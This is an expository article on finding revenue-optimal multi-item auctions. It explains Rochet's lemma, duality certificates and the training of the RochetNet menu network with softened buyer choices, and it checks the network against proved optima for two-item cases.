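# Finding optimal auctions with neural networks and proving them with duality

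## The problem of selling several items, and the method in outline

Optimal auction design is the study of how to earn the most from selling goods when only the buyers know how much they value them. The seller represents beliefs about these values as a probability distribution and commits to a way of selling before any buyer arrives. Economists have had a complete answer for a single item since 1981, but for two or more items they have answers only in special cases, even when there is just one buyer. Since 2017, researchers have used neural networks to work on the problem. A computer searches numerically for a good way to sell in a small case, a person works out the rule behind the result and guesses how it extends, and someone then has to prove that no other way of selling could earn more.

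### Mechanisms and menus

A mechanism is a rule that determines, from the buyers' reported values, who gets which items with what probability and what they pay. It is incentive compatible, or truthful, if no buyer can gain by misreporting their values. It is individually rational if no buyer who reports truthfully ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. The seller wants the mechanism with the highest expected revenue among those that meet both conditions. With several bidders, many researchers require dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), a stronger kind of truthfulness in which no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the other bidders report. With one buyer, the two notions of truthfulness are equivalent.

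The seller can consider only truthful mechanisms without losing revenue, even though real bidders often shade their bids. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, calls the reason the revelation principle. In any auction game, a clerk could ask each bidder for their values and then play the game for them exactly as they would have played it themselves. Nobody would gain by lying to the clerk, and the goods and payments would be the same as before.

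With one buyer, a truthful mechanism is equivalent to a menu: a list of offers, each an allocation with a price, from which the buyer picks the best. The menu always includes the option to take nothing and pay nothing. Some offers may be lotteries, which give an item with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and a seller can earn more by including them. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, work out the case of a buyer whose value for the first item is uniform between 4 and 16 and for the second between 4 and 7. The best menu charges 12 for both items, or 8 for the second item plus a 50% chance of the first. Getting the first item for certain therefore costs 4 more, which is worth paying exactly when the buyer values that item above 8. The uncertainty makes the cheaper offer unattractive enough that buyers who value the first item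 highly pay for both.

That buyer is additive, meaning they value a set of items at the sum of their values for the individual items, as they might with a kettle and a pair of shoes. A unit-demand buyer can use only one item, so they value a set at the value of its best item. For example, two hotel rooms for the same night are worth no more to them than the nicer room. Grand bundling means offering only the full set, at one price. For a unit-demand buyer, this is the same as offering a choice of any one item at that price.

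### One item, and why the answer does not carry over

Myerson solved the single-item problem for any number of bidders. With one bidder, the optimal auction is a take-it-or-leave-it price. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and the item is worth nothing to the seller. At a price of p, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so expected revenue is p(100 − p)/100, which reaches its maximum of 25 at p = 50. The item then goes unsold half the time, even though the buyer values it more than the seller does. The seller accepts this inefficiency because high-value buyers would have no reason to pay more if the seller were willing to sell for less.

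With more bidders, the optimal auction uses what economists now call the virtual value, t − (1 − F(t))/f(t), where t is the bidder's value, F(t) is the probability of a value no higher than t, and f is the density. When virtual values rise with t, the item goes to the bidder with the highest one, provided that virtual value exceeds the seller's own value for the item. In the uniform example, the virtual value is 2t − 100, which crosses zero at 50, the same posted price as before.

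The derivation relies on each buyer's value being a single number, so that values lie on a line. A buyer with value 70 can claim a value of 69, a buyer with value 69 can claim 68, and so on. If nobody gains from the smallest understatement, and a higher report never lowers the chance of getting the item, then nobody gains from any lie. So the theorist knows in advance which incentive constraints bind (which lies limit the seller's revenue), can solve them for the payments, and only has to choose who gets the item.

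A buyer's values for two items form a point in a square, and such points can't be ranked from low to high as single values can. A buyer with values 0.9 and 0.4 could pretend to care less about the first item, the second, or both. A seller who prices the items separately must guard against buyers understating one value, while a seller who offers only the bundle must guard against buyers understating the total. Which lies matter therefore depends on the mechanism, which the seller has yet to find. Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, also attribute the difficulty to not knowing in advance in which direction the constraints bind. According to Rochet and Stole (2003), in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, most applications assume a single dimension of private information, largely to make the optimum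 easier to find.

### Rochet's lemma and the revenue formula

A lemma of Jean-Charles Rochet's replaces the tangle of possible lies with a condition on the shape of one function. Write x for the buyer's list of values, a(x) for the probabilities with which the mechanism allocates each item, and p(x) for the payment. The utility function

u(x) = a(x)·x − p(x)

is the net gain that the mechanism leaves to a truthful buyer with values x. The mechanism is truthful exactly when u is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, and its gradient ∇u(x), the list of its slopes in each value, equals a(x) at almost every x.

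If the mechanism is truthful, then u(x) is the maximum of a(x′)·x − p(x′) over all reports x′. Each of these functions is linear in x, so their maximum is convex, and its gradient at x is the gradient of the function that attains the maximum there, which is a(x). Conversely, suppose u is convex with gradient a. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so u(x) ≥ u(x′) + a(x′)·(x − x′). The right-hand side simplifies to a(x′)·x − p(x′), which is what a buyer with values x would get by reporting x′, so the buyer cannot gain by lying.

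Revenue follows at once. The payment is p(x) = a(x)·x − u(x), and a(x) is ∇u(x), so with density f the expected revenue is

∫ (∇u(x)·x − u(x)) f(x) dx.

The seller now chooses a single function, u. It must be convex and nonnegative (individual rationality), and its slopes must be valid probabilities. Each slope lies between 0 and 1 for an additive buyer, while for a unit-demand buyer, who wants at most one item, the slopes are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. The two terms in the formula conflict because giving an item to low-value buyers makes u slope upward early, and since the slopes of a convex function never fall, everyone with a higher value then keeps more.

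As a check, the posted price of 50 corresponds to u(x) = max(0, x − 50). When x is above 50, the slope is 1 and the bracketed expression is x − (x − 50) = 50. When x is below 50, the bracketed expression is zero. Half the buyers have values above 50, so the average revenue is 25.

### Two items, worked in full

If a single additive buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform on [0,1], a seller who knew both values would charge their sum and earn 1 on average.

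Selling the items separately means solving the single-item problem twice. Each item sells at a price of 0.5 with probability one half, so the expected revenue is 0.25 per item and 0.5 in total.

The seller could instead offer only the bundle, at a price b of at most 1. The buyer refuses when the two values add up to less than b, which happens on a triangle of area b²/2. Revenue is b(1 − b²/2), which is highest at b = √(2/3), about 0.816. The triangle then has area one third, so revenue is two thirds of 0.816, or about 0.544. Bundling helps because totals vary less than single values do, relative to their size. A buyer with a low value for one item often has a higher value for the other, so a single price near the middle of the range of totals sells to two buyers in three.

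It also loses some buyers needlessly. Somebody with values 0.75 and 0.05 walks away from the bundle at 0.816 and would gladly have paid 0.7 for the first item. The optimal menu, as Daskalakis and colleagues state it, offers either item alone for 2/3 and both for (4 − √2)/3, about 0.862. Its utility function is the largest of 0, x₁ − 2/3, x₂ − 2/3 and x₁ + x₂ − 0.862, and it cuts the square of possible values into four regions:

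| Choice | Who makes it | Probability | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | both values below 2/3, total below 0.862 | 0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 only | x₁ above 2/3, x₂ below 0.195 | 0.0651 | 0.667 | 0.0434 |
| Item 2 only | x₂ above 2/3, x₁ below 0.195 | 0.0651 | 0.667 | 0.0434 |
| Both | everyone else | 0.5365 | 0.862 | 0.4624 |

The total is exactly (12 + 2√2)/27, or about 0.549. This is roughly a tenth more than selling the items separately and less than one per cent more than selling only the bundle. Exactly a third of buyers get nothing, as when only the bundle is sold, but they are not all the same buyers.

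*A Tale of Two Monopolies* (Chen and Gui, 2026) characterises optimal menus by the revenue effect of small price changes, and a similar calculation gives the number 2/3. Let p be the price of item 1 alone and s the extra charge for adding item 2. Suppose the seller raises p by a tiny amount ε and keeps the bundle price fixed. The buyers of item 1 alone, a share (1 − p)s of the total, each pay ε more. A share εs stop buying, and the seller loses p on each of them. Another share, ε(1 − p), switch to the bundle and each pay s more. The total change in revenue is εs(2 − 3p), which is zero at p = 2/3. The same calculation for the bundle price gives (4 − √2)/3.

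This shows only that small changes to the two prices do not help. Some menu with lotteries, or with a hundred offers, might still bring in 0.55, and ruling that out requires a different kind of argument. Chen and Gui describe the known proofs as involved even for two items with uniformly distributed values.

Small changes in the problem can also change the optimal mechanism. If both values are uniform on [c, c + 1] and c is at least about 0.077, selling only the bundle is optimal, a result of Pavlov's that Daskalakis and colleagues cite. Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari (2016), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer*, solved the case of two values uniform on any rectangle. The optimal menu has one of eight structures, each with at most four offers. For other distributions, optimal menus may need infinitely many offers, and revenue can fall when the buyer's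 values go up. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) write in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* that no unified theory comparable to Myerson's exists for several items.

Exact answers are even rarer with two bidders. Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, give the first closed-form optimum for several additive bidders and several items with independent, identically distributed continuous values. Their theorem covers values uniform on [c, c + 1] with c at least 91/15 (just over 6). The bidder with the higher total value gets both items, unless each bidder values a different item more than the other bidder does by over 1/3, in which case each gets one. If both totals are below a reserve price, the seller keeps both items.

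A seller who accepts less than the optimal revenue has an easier problem. *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) proves that for independent values, the better of item pricing and bundle pricing always earns at least a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue. Neither scheme has such a guarantee on its own. The result is reassuring for practice, but it does not identify the optimum.

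### The first automated attempts

In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design a new mechanism for each setting, an approach called automated mechanism design. They studied settings without payments and found that the search for the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete even with two agents. If the designer allows lotteries, the problem becomes a linear program, in which a linear quantity is maximised under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it. Myerson had already noted that the auction problem has this form whenever the number of possible values is finite. *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* reports the first experiments, in which a commercial solver recovered Myerson's auction.

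The main difficulty with writing an auction as a linear program is the program's size. The designer replaces the continuum of values with a grid, gives every combination of reports its own unknown probabilities and payments, and adds a constraint for every possible lie. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, did this for two bidders and three items with five possible values per item. Each bidder then has 125 possible reports, which makes 15,625 combinations. Each combination has six probabilities and two payments, for a total of 125,000 unknowns. Each bidder also has 124 possible lies at each combination, which makes nearly four million constraints. The program ran for 69 hours. With ten values per item, it would have about two billion constraints. The grid also distorts the problem, because a bidder whose true values fall between its points may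 still gain by lying.

Better encodings help in some cases, but Liu and colleagues show that the problem itself is hard. Even with one additive buyer and independent, identically distributed values, computing the optimal revenue exactly is #P-hard when the number of possible values can grow. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial puzzles. A designer can also search only within a family of mechanisms with a few adjustable parameters, but *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that choosing a good family still takes human insight.

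Another drawback of a linear program is that it outputs a table of numbers for one grid, one distribution and one number of items, while a theorist needs a formula for a theorem about n items.

### Four steps from a network to a theorem

Hashimoto and colleagues also start with numerical computation, but their method goes further. They first train RochetNet, a one-layer network that represents a menu, on a case with two or three items. The network is truthful by construction, so training only has to increase revenue. The result is a candidate, meaning a mechanism suggested by computation but not yet proved optimal.

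The second step is to interpret the candidate and generalise it. If a network produced prices of 0.667 and 0.862 in the uniform example, somebody would still have to recognise them as 2/3 and (4 − √2)/3, then conjecture what happens with other distributions or more items. Hashimoto and colleagues call this part "educated guesswork", and it can go wrong.

The third step is to find an upper bound on revenue. Maximising revenue over mechanisms is the primal problem, and the dual problem minimises an upper bound on that revenue. No mechanism can earn more than the value of any feasible dual solution, even if it uses lotteries or a menu of a hundred offers. The task is to construct one such solution explicitly, as a dual certificate that anyone can check.

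The fourth step is to show that the bound equals the candidate's revenue, which proves that the candidate is optimal. For the two uniform items, Daskalakis and colleagues construct a dual solution whose value equals the menu's revenue, (12 + 2√2)/27, so no mechanism can earn 0.55. They found their mechanisms by working backwards from the duality theorem, without using a network. The proof would be equally good for a candidate found by a network, because it doesn't depend on where the candidate came from.

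## Training a network whose every output is a truthful mechanism

Rochet's lemma turns the search for a truthful mechanism into a search for a convex function u whose slopes are valid probabilities. To do this, a computer needs a way to represent such functions with finitely many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a way to improve the weights. RochetNet, the single-buyer network of Dütting and colleagues, builds u out of flat pieces.

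### The network is a menu

For m items and J pieces, the network computes

u(x) = max{0, a₁·x − p₁, …, a_J·x − p_J}.

Each piece is a linear function of the buyer's values x. Its slopes a_j are m probabilities, one for each item, and its intercept is −p_j, where p_j is a price. Piece j is therefore an offer on a menu. A buyer with values x who takes it pays p_j, receives the items with probabilities a_j, and gains a_j·x − p_j. The zero is the option to take nothing and pay nothing. The buyer's allocation is given by the slopes of whichever piece is largest at x, and the payment is that piece's price.

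The optimal menu for two uniform items can be written as three linear pieces, with slopes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and prices 0.667, 0.667 and 0.862. For a buyer with values 0.9 and 0.4, the pieces equal 0.233, −0.267 and 0.438. The third is the largest, so the buyer gets both items and pays 0.862.

The mechanism is truthful for any weights. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so u meets the conditions of Rochet's lemma if its slopes are valid probabilities. Truthfulness also follows more directly, because the buyer's report affects only which offer the network selects, not the menu itself, and the network selects the best offer for the reported values. If the buyer above claimed to value the second item at only 0.1, the network would select the first item alone, and the buyer's true gain would be 0.233 instead of 0.438. Individual rationality holds because the maximum always includes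 zero, so the utility of a truthful buyer is never negative.

So even a network with random weights is a truthful mechanism, though probably a poor one. For example, if every price is far too high, nobody buys and nobody has a reason to lie. RegretNet, the same researchers' network for several bidders, doesn't have this guarantee and is only approximately truthful.

Training must keep the slopes valid probabilities. For an additive buyer, Dütting and colleagues reset any probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1 after each update. For a unit-demand buyer, whose probabilities must also add up to at most 1, they suggest a softmax, which takes the exponential of each number in a list and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive shares that add up to 1. An extra entry for "no item" lets the items' shares add up to less than 1.

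Giving a unit-demand buyer at most one item does not reduce the seller's revenue. If a truthful mechanism sometimes allocates several items, the seller can keep all but the one the buyer likes best. The buyer can use only one item, so they are equally happy, and the payments do not change. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore model an allocation as a lottery over n + 1 outcomes, one for each of the n items and one for receiving no item.

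Prices need no bounds. An offer with a negative price pays the buyer to take it, which is bad for revenue, but the mechanism is still truthful.

### The training loop

In their standard set-up, Dütting and colleagues use 1,000 offers. They draw the allocation probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and set every price to zero, so at the start the seller is giving away lotteries. With two items, the network has 3,000 weights: 2,000 probabilities and 1,000 prices. Training then repeats the following steps:

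1. Draw 32,768 buyers from the value distribution.
2. Compute what each buyer would gain from each offer, and let each buyer choose.
3. Average the payments to estimate revenue.
4. Compute the gradient, which is the rate at which this average changes with each weight.
5. Move every weight a small step in the direction that raises revenue, then restore the bounds on the probabilities.

For the fifth step they use Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that carries momentum from one update to the next, with a learning rate (a step-size setting) of 0.1. They run 20,000 iterations with fresh buyers each time, for a total of about 655 million simulated buyers. This took about ten minutes on graphics processors for two items, compared with 11 hours for RegretNet. They then measure the finished menu's revenue on 10,000 new buyers.

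Training maximises revenue directly, whereas most neural networks learn by comparing their outputs with correct answers. The method therefore requires no examples of good auctions and can be used where the optimal auction is unknown.

### Why the simulated buyers choose imprecisely

The fourth step fails if the second is carried out literally. Suppose there is one item, the buyer's value x is uniform on [0,1], and the menu's only offer is the item for certain at price p. Expected revenue is p(1 − p), and its gradient, 1 − 2p, is zero at the familiar price of 0.5.

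Suppose each simulated buyer chooses exactly as a real one would. A buyer with a value above p pays p, so the payment rises one for one with the price. A buyer with a value below p pays nothing, and still pays nothing after a tiny change in the price. The gradient is therefore 1 for each buyer who buys and 0 for everyone else, and its average is the share who buy, 1 − p.

This is positive at every price below 1, so training keeps raising the price until nobody buys. The calculation leaves out the sales that a higher price loses:

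| Price | Gain from those who still buy | Loss from those who stop buying | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

In a sample of ten buyers with values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, five buy at a price of 0.50 and the seller earns 2.50. Revenue rises steadily to 2.75 at a price of 0.55, then drops to about 2.20 just above it, because the buyer with value 0.55 no longer buys. The derivative measures the steady rises between buyers' values but misses the sudden drops at those values. A larger sample makes the drops smaller and more frequent, but the derivative still misses them.

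The remedy is to blur the choice during training. Instead of taking the best offer for certain, a simulated buyer takes offer j with probability

s_j(x) = exp(κ(a_j·x − p_j)) / Σ_k exp(κ(a_k·x − p_k)),

where the sum includes the option of taking nothing. This is a softmax of the buyer's gains multiplied by a constant κ, which sets how sharp the choice is. Its inverse, 1/κ, is called the temperature. The larger κ is, the more reliably the buyer takes the best offer.

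With one item and one offer, the formula reduces to a purchase probability of s = 1/(1 + exp(−κ(x − p))). If κ is 10 and the price is 0.5, someone with a value of 0.6 buys with probability 0.73 and someone with a value of 0.4 with probability 0.27. The simulated payment is now ps, and its derivative with respect to the price has two terms:

s − pκs(1 − s).

The first term averages to roughly 1 − p, as before. In the second term, κs(1 − s) is close to zero except for buyers whose values are near the price, and the area under this curve is about 1. With a uniform density, the second term therefore averages to about −p. The sum is about 1 − 2p, which accounts for the lost sales.

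Training now converges to the right price, 0.5. If the price starts at 0.2 and moves by a tenth of the gradient at each step, it goes to 0.26, 0.308 and 0.346. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, so after twenty steps the price is within 0.004 of 0.5.

Blurring matters even more for the allocation probabilities. Under an exact choice, the revenue from a buyer is the price of the offer they take, and the probabilities do not appear in that price. Their gradient is zero, so they would keep their random starting values for ever. With the softmax, raising offer j's probability of giving item i changes the simulated payment at the rate

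κs_j(p_j − r)x_i,

where r is the buyer's average payment across the whole menu. The rate is positive for offers that cost more than r and negative for offers that cost less. Training thus improves the expensive offers and spoils the cheap ones, which is how the half-chance lottery in the earlier example raised revenue.

Only the simulated buyers used in training are imprecise. After training, the mechanism drops the softmax and gives the buyer the best offer for the values they report, so it is exactly truthful.

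### How sharp the choice should be

If κ is too small, training finds the best menu for simulated buyers who sometimes pay more than an item is worth to them and sometimes turn down an item priced below its value to them. If κ is too large, almost no simulated buyers contribute to the lost-sales term. At κ = 1,000, the term comes almost entirely from buyers whose values are within 0.005 of the price. A batch of 128 typically contains one such buyer or none, and a buyer whose value equals the price contributes a huge amount. The term is still correct on average, but it is very noisy from batch to batch.

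The one-item example can be calculated for several values of κ. The last two columns give the standard error of the gradient estimate at a price of 0.4, where the true gradient is 0.2:

| κ | Price that training settles at | Noise with 128 buyers | Noise with 32,768 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.503 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.029 |

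Dütting and colleagues set κ to 1,000, which makes the choice sharp and so calls for a large batch. At that setting, the noise would be more than twice the gradient with 128 buyers per step, but it is about a seventh of the gradient with the 32,768 they use.

Blurring causes unusually little error for the uniform distribution. Because the density is flat, buyers who wrongly accept an offer almost cancel out those who wrongly refuse it, so even κ = 10 gives nearly the right price. Hertrich, Tao and Végh (2023) prove in *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* that, for any distribution with bounded density, the difference between blurred and true revenue shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sharpness parameter κ, so a user can choose κ to meet a target accuracy.

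The right κ also depends on the units. If the seller switches from dollars to cents, every gain becomes a hundred times larger, and κ has to be a hundred times smaller to produce the same behaviour.

Softer choices can work well. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) trains menus for several bidders at a temperature of 0.03 (κ of about 33), with 3,000 sampled values per update and 10,000 updates. In most of its runs, the networks converge quickly and then keep oscillating, and the final results depend little on these settings. The oscillation may be harmless when the goal is only good revenue, but it makes it harder for a theorist to recognise exact values, such as two thirds from 0.667.

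### Menu size and the starting point

A long menu is useful because the best menu may be long, or even infinite, and because spare offers make training less likely to get stuck.

Suppose half the buyers have values spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, and the other half between 0.9 and 1. If a network makes a single offer of the whole item and its price starts at zero, training raises the price to about 0.3, for a revenue of 0.3. It stops there because any small increase would lose more revenue from buyers who leave than it would gain from those who stay. A price of 0.9 would sell only to the upper half and earn 0.45, but training would have to pass through prices with lower revenue to reach it.

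A second offer opens a way round. Let the first offer give the item with probability q at a price of 0.3q, and let the second give it for certain at 0.9 − 0.6q. The lower half of buyers take the first offer and the upper half take the second, so revenue is

½(0.3q) + ½(0.9 − 0.6q) = 0.45 − 0.15q.

At q = 1 the two offers are identical, and both sell the item for 0.3. As q falls to zero, revenue climbs steadily to 0.45, so the price of 0.3 is no longer a local maximum. The intermediate mechanisms use lotteries, but the final one is a simple posted price.

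Hertrich and colleagues prove a similar result in general. Any two menus with enough offers are ε-mode-connected, which means that a continuous path of menus joins them and revenue along it never falls more than ε below that of the worse of the two. If the buyer's values add up to at most 1, menus of (4/ε²)²ⁿ offers are enough for n items, whatever the distribution of values. The result can fail for menus with a single offer, and they give an example with two disconnected local maxima.

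For two items and ε = 0.1, that number is about 26 billion, so the theorem does not directly apply to a menu of 1,000. Hertrich and colleagues also prove a theorem that is closer to practice. It requires that, out of the J + 1 options in each menu (including taking nothing), some set of at most √(J + 1) contains the buyer's choice with probability at least 1 − ε. They cite an experiment by Dütting and co-authors on a problem whose optimal menu is infinite. The network had 10,000 offers available, but a large sample of test buyers chose only 59 of them. That is fewer than √10,000 = 100, so the condition appears to hold there.

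Even so, the existence of a connecting path does not guarantee that training will follow it. The path may slope slightly downhill at first, and gradient ascent uses only the local slope. Hertrich and colleagues offer their theorems as an intuition for why training succeeds, and suggest enlarging the menu and retraining if it gets stuck. Another easy check is to restart from different random lotteries, since if two runs end with different revenues, at least one has missed the optimum.

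A menu of 1,000 offers has become a common starting size. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023) uses the same number in an adaptation of RochetNet for selling information, where each offer is a statistical experiment with a price. The main drawback of a longer menu is the extra computing time, because every simulated buyer has to evaluate every offer.

With many items, however, a list of offers can become impractically long even when the best mechanism is simple. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who values each of m goods at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Selling every good separately at a price of 1 is optimal. A menu for this rule needs an entry for every possible bundle, or 1,024 entries for ten goods and over a million for twenty.

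Ma and colleagues' alternative, TEDI, trains a network that computes a price for any allocation, so it needs no list. In the ten-good example it earned over 98% of the optimal revenue, against 81.1% for MenuNet, an earlier network that uses a list. Because the buyer chooses from a continuum of allocations, the usual softmax is impractical, so they developed a sampling method to estimate the gradient. The plain list is still easier to train and much easier to read in the two- and three-item cases that theorists use to form conjectures.

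### Where the simulated buyers come from

A seller who has only past data must train on a fixed set of buyers and risks overfitting the menu to them. A theorist who knows the distribution can draw new buyers at every step with almost no computation. The alternative to sampling is to place values on a grid, as MenuNet does. This removes the sampling noise, but it brings back the rapid growth in problem size and the distortion that a grid causes in a linear program.

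Using more buyers also gives more accurate digits. For runs with up to ten items, Dütting and colleagues used 10,000 offers. After the usual training, they added 20 iterations with a learning rate of 0.001 and about a billion buyers per iteration. They also required the menu to treat the items symmetrically, which loses no revenue when the value distribution is symmetric. This improved accuracy and saved time, especially with nine and ten items. Training took about 13 hours.

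They also used a billion buyers to measure the final revenue. In the two-item uniform example, the best menu earns only 0.005 more than the best bundle price. An estimate from 10,000 buyers has a standard error of about 0.004, which is too large to reliably distinguish the two. With a billion buyers, the error is about 0.00001.

### What a rich class of functions guarantees

With enough linear pieces, RochetNet can approximate any convex u with admissible slopes as closely as desired. Revenue depends on both the values and the slopes of u. When convex functions converge, their slopes also converge at almost every point, so the revenue converges too. Some setting of the weights therefore earns nearly as much as the best mechanism of any kind, even one with an infinite menu.

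Hertrich and colleagues prove a bound on how many pieces suffice. By rounding the allocations and adjusting the prices, they cut a long menu to at most (4/ε²)ⁿ different allocations for n items and lose at most ε in revenue. For two items and ε = 0.1, this worst-case bound is 160,000. The 59 offers used in the experiment above suggest that real problems often need far fewer.

The guarantee concerns what the network can represent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether training goes smoothly, since avoiding poor local optima is of little use if the network can't represent the best mechanism. RochetNet represents mechanisms well if its menu is long enough, but the user doesn't know in advance how long that is. Even with a long enough menu, there is no general proof that training finds the best weights.

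Every menu is truthful, so a trained menu's revenue is a lower bound on the optimal revenue, apart from sampling error. A longer menu or a better starting point can only raise that bound. If ten runs all stop at 0.549, there is good reason to suspect that 0.549 is the optimum, but all ten could have missed the same better menu.

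## Checking a trained network against known answers

A training run can stop at a menu that is good but not optimal, so a theorist needs some reason to trust the method before basing a conjecture on its output. One test is to train the network on problems that economists have already solved. Dütting and colleagues ran such tests for RochetNet in a paper they first posted in 2017 and published in a journal in 2024.

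### Five problems with proved optima

The table covers five problems with one buyer and two items. "Best single price" is the most a seller can earn by offering only the bundle or, if the buyer is unit-demand, by charging the same price for each item.

| Buyer | Values | Exact optimum | Reported optimum | RochetNet | Best single price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | both uniform on [0,1] | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
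| Additive | uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 9.778 | 9.781 | 9.779 | 9.627 |
| Additive | spread evenly over a triangle | 0.385 | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.385 |
| Unit-demand | both uniform on [0,1] | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| Unit-demand | both uniform on [2,3] | 2.133 | 2.137 | 2.136 | 2.113 |

RochetNet comes within 0.05% of the reported optimum every time. The reported optima differ slightly from the exact ones, evidently because they are averages over a sample of test buyers.

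The third and fourth rows show this. In the third, the two values are uniformly distributed over all pairs that add up to at most 1. Suppose the seller knew the ratio of the values. Whatever the ratio, the total exceeds b with probability 1 − b², so the best price for the bundle is 1/√3, or about 0.577, which earns 0.385. Knowing the ratio can't hurt the seller, and the seller can charge this price without knowing it, so the price is optimal. In the fourth row, the larger of two uniform values exceeds p with probability 1 − p², so the best common price is again 0.577 and earns 0.385. The two problems have the same optimal revenue, but the reported figures are 0.388 and 0.384. With 10,000 test buyers, the standard error is about 0.003.

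The second and fifth rows are harder tests because their optimal menus contain lotteries, so the network has to find the right probabilities as well as the right prices. In the fifth row, Pavlov's optimal menu offers either item for about 2.282, or a coin toss between them for about 2.115. The coin toss's price is lower by 1/6, so buyers whose values for the two items differ by less than 1/3 prefer it to buying either item outright.

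Dütting and colleagues also compare the allocations. They plot the probability of getting each item at every point in the square of possible values and overlay the proved boundaries as dashed lines. RochetNet's regions match the proved ones almost exactly, and RegretNet's match well but have less sharp boundaries. On test buyers for the first problem, RegretNet earns 0.554, above the optimum of 0.550. A mechanism that leaves some gain from lying can earn more than any truthful one, so revenue above a proved optimum may mean that buyers can gain by lying. *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching* (2021), which tests another approximately truthful network on single-buyer problems, also attributes that network's slight excess over the optimum to small regret. RochetNet has no regret, so it can exceed the optimum only through sampling error.

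Later work extends these tests. For up to six items with uniformly distributed values, the optimal auction is the Straight-Jacket Auction, a menu with one price for each bundle size. Hertrich and colleagues report that RochetNet achieves 99.9% of its revenue. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* recovers the known optimal menus in two problems of selling information, with revenues of 0.125 and 0.167. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) applies the menu approach to several bidders.

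All this is good evidence that the method works on small problems with short optimal menus, but weaker evidence that it works on other problems, because the ones theorists have solved tend to have simple answers.

### Why revenue is not enough

In the uniform example, selling only the bundle earns 0.544, less than 1% below the optimum. A researcher who looked only at revenue might accept either menu, but the two treat about 15% of buyers differently. Under the optimal menu, 13% of buyers take a single item. If the seller offered only the bundle, most of them would buy it and the rest would buy nothing. Another 2% would buy the bundle at 0.816, its price when sold alone, but not at 0.862, its price in the optimal menu. The difference is obvious in a plot, where the region where nobody buys is a triangle under bundling and a pentagon under the optimal menu.

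The gap is even smaller with more items. In an early run with ten uniform items, Dütting and colleagues report revenue of 2.495 from selling the items separately, 3.457 from selling only the bundle and 3.459 from RochetNet. The difference between the last two is much smaller than their standard errors, which are about 0.01 each.

Revenue is also a poor guide to exact prices, since it hardly changes when prices are near the optimum. If the seller in the uniform example sets both single-item prices wrong by e and keeps the bundle price fixed, revenue falls by about 0.59e². A training run that comes within 0.00001 of the optimal revenue could still produce single-item prices of 0.663 or 0.671 instead of 0.667. To recognise 2/3, a theorist has to examine the menu and the share of buyers who take each offer.

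### Checking a run when the answer is unknown

The most basic check is to measure revenue on new buyers. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* proves a guarantee for menus fixed before the test buyers are drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ, true revenue is no lower than the test average minus

c√(ln(1/δ)/(2L)),

where c is the largest possible payment and L is the number of test buyers. For the optimal menu in the uniform example, c is 0.862. At 95% confidence, 10,000 buyers give a margin of about 0.011, so the test would guarantee only about 0.539, which is less than the bundle earns. With a billion buyers the margin is about 0.00003. Anyone who uses a test sample to pick the best of several runs needs another sample to measure the winner.

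Comparing two menus takes fewer buyers if both are tested on the same sample, because most of the sampling error cancels out. With 10,000 shared buyers, the standard error of the difference between the optimal menu and the best bundle price is about 0.0017. The true difference is 0.005, so 10,000 buyers are usually enough to tell which menu is better.

Training from several random starts can reveal a run that got stuck. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* averages five runs, which agree to four significant digits in its two benchmark problems. Agreement is less reassuring if few starts lead to the best menu. If only one in five does, ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), which deals with bidders whose values are related, uses 100 runs per distribution. Ordinary training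 reaches near-optimal revenue for at least one distribution, but others need extra techniques. Some of these enforce monotonicity, meaning that a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. A monotone network can lose this property with further training.

Two more checks are to enlarge the menu and to sharpen the simulated buyers' choices by raising κ (lowering the softmax temperature). If the menu was long enough and κ high enough, neither change should move the prices by much. The error bound that Hertrich and colleagues prove for the softmax is little help at the usual settings. It grows with the number of offers, and with 1,000 offers and κ = 1,000 it exceeds the most that any buyer could pay. Comparing revenue on the same buyers with and without the softmax is more useful.

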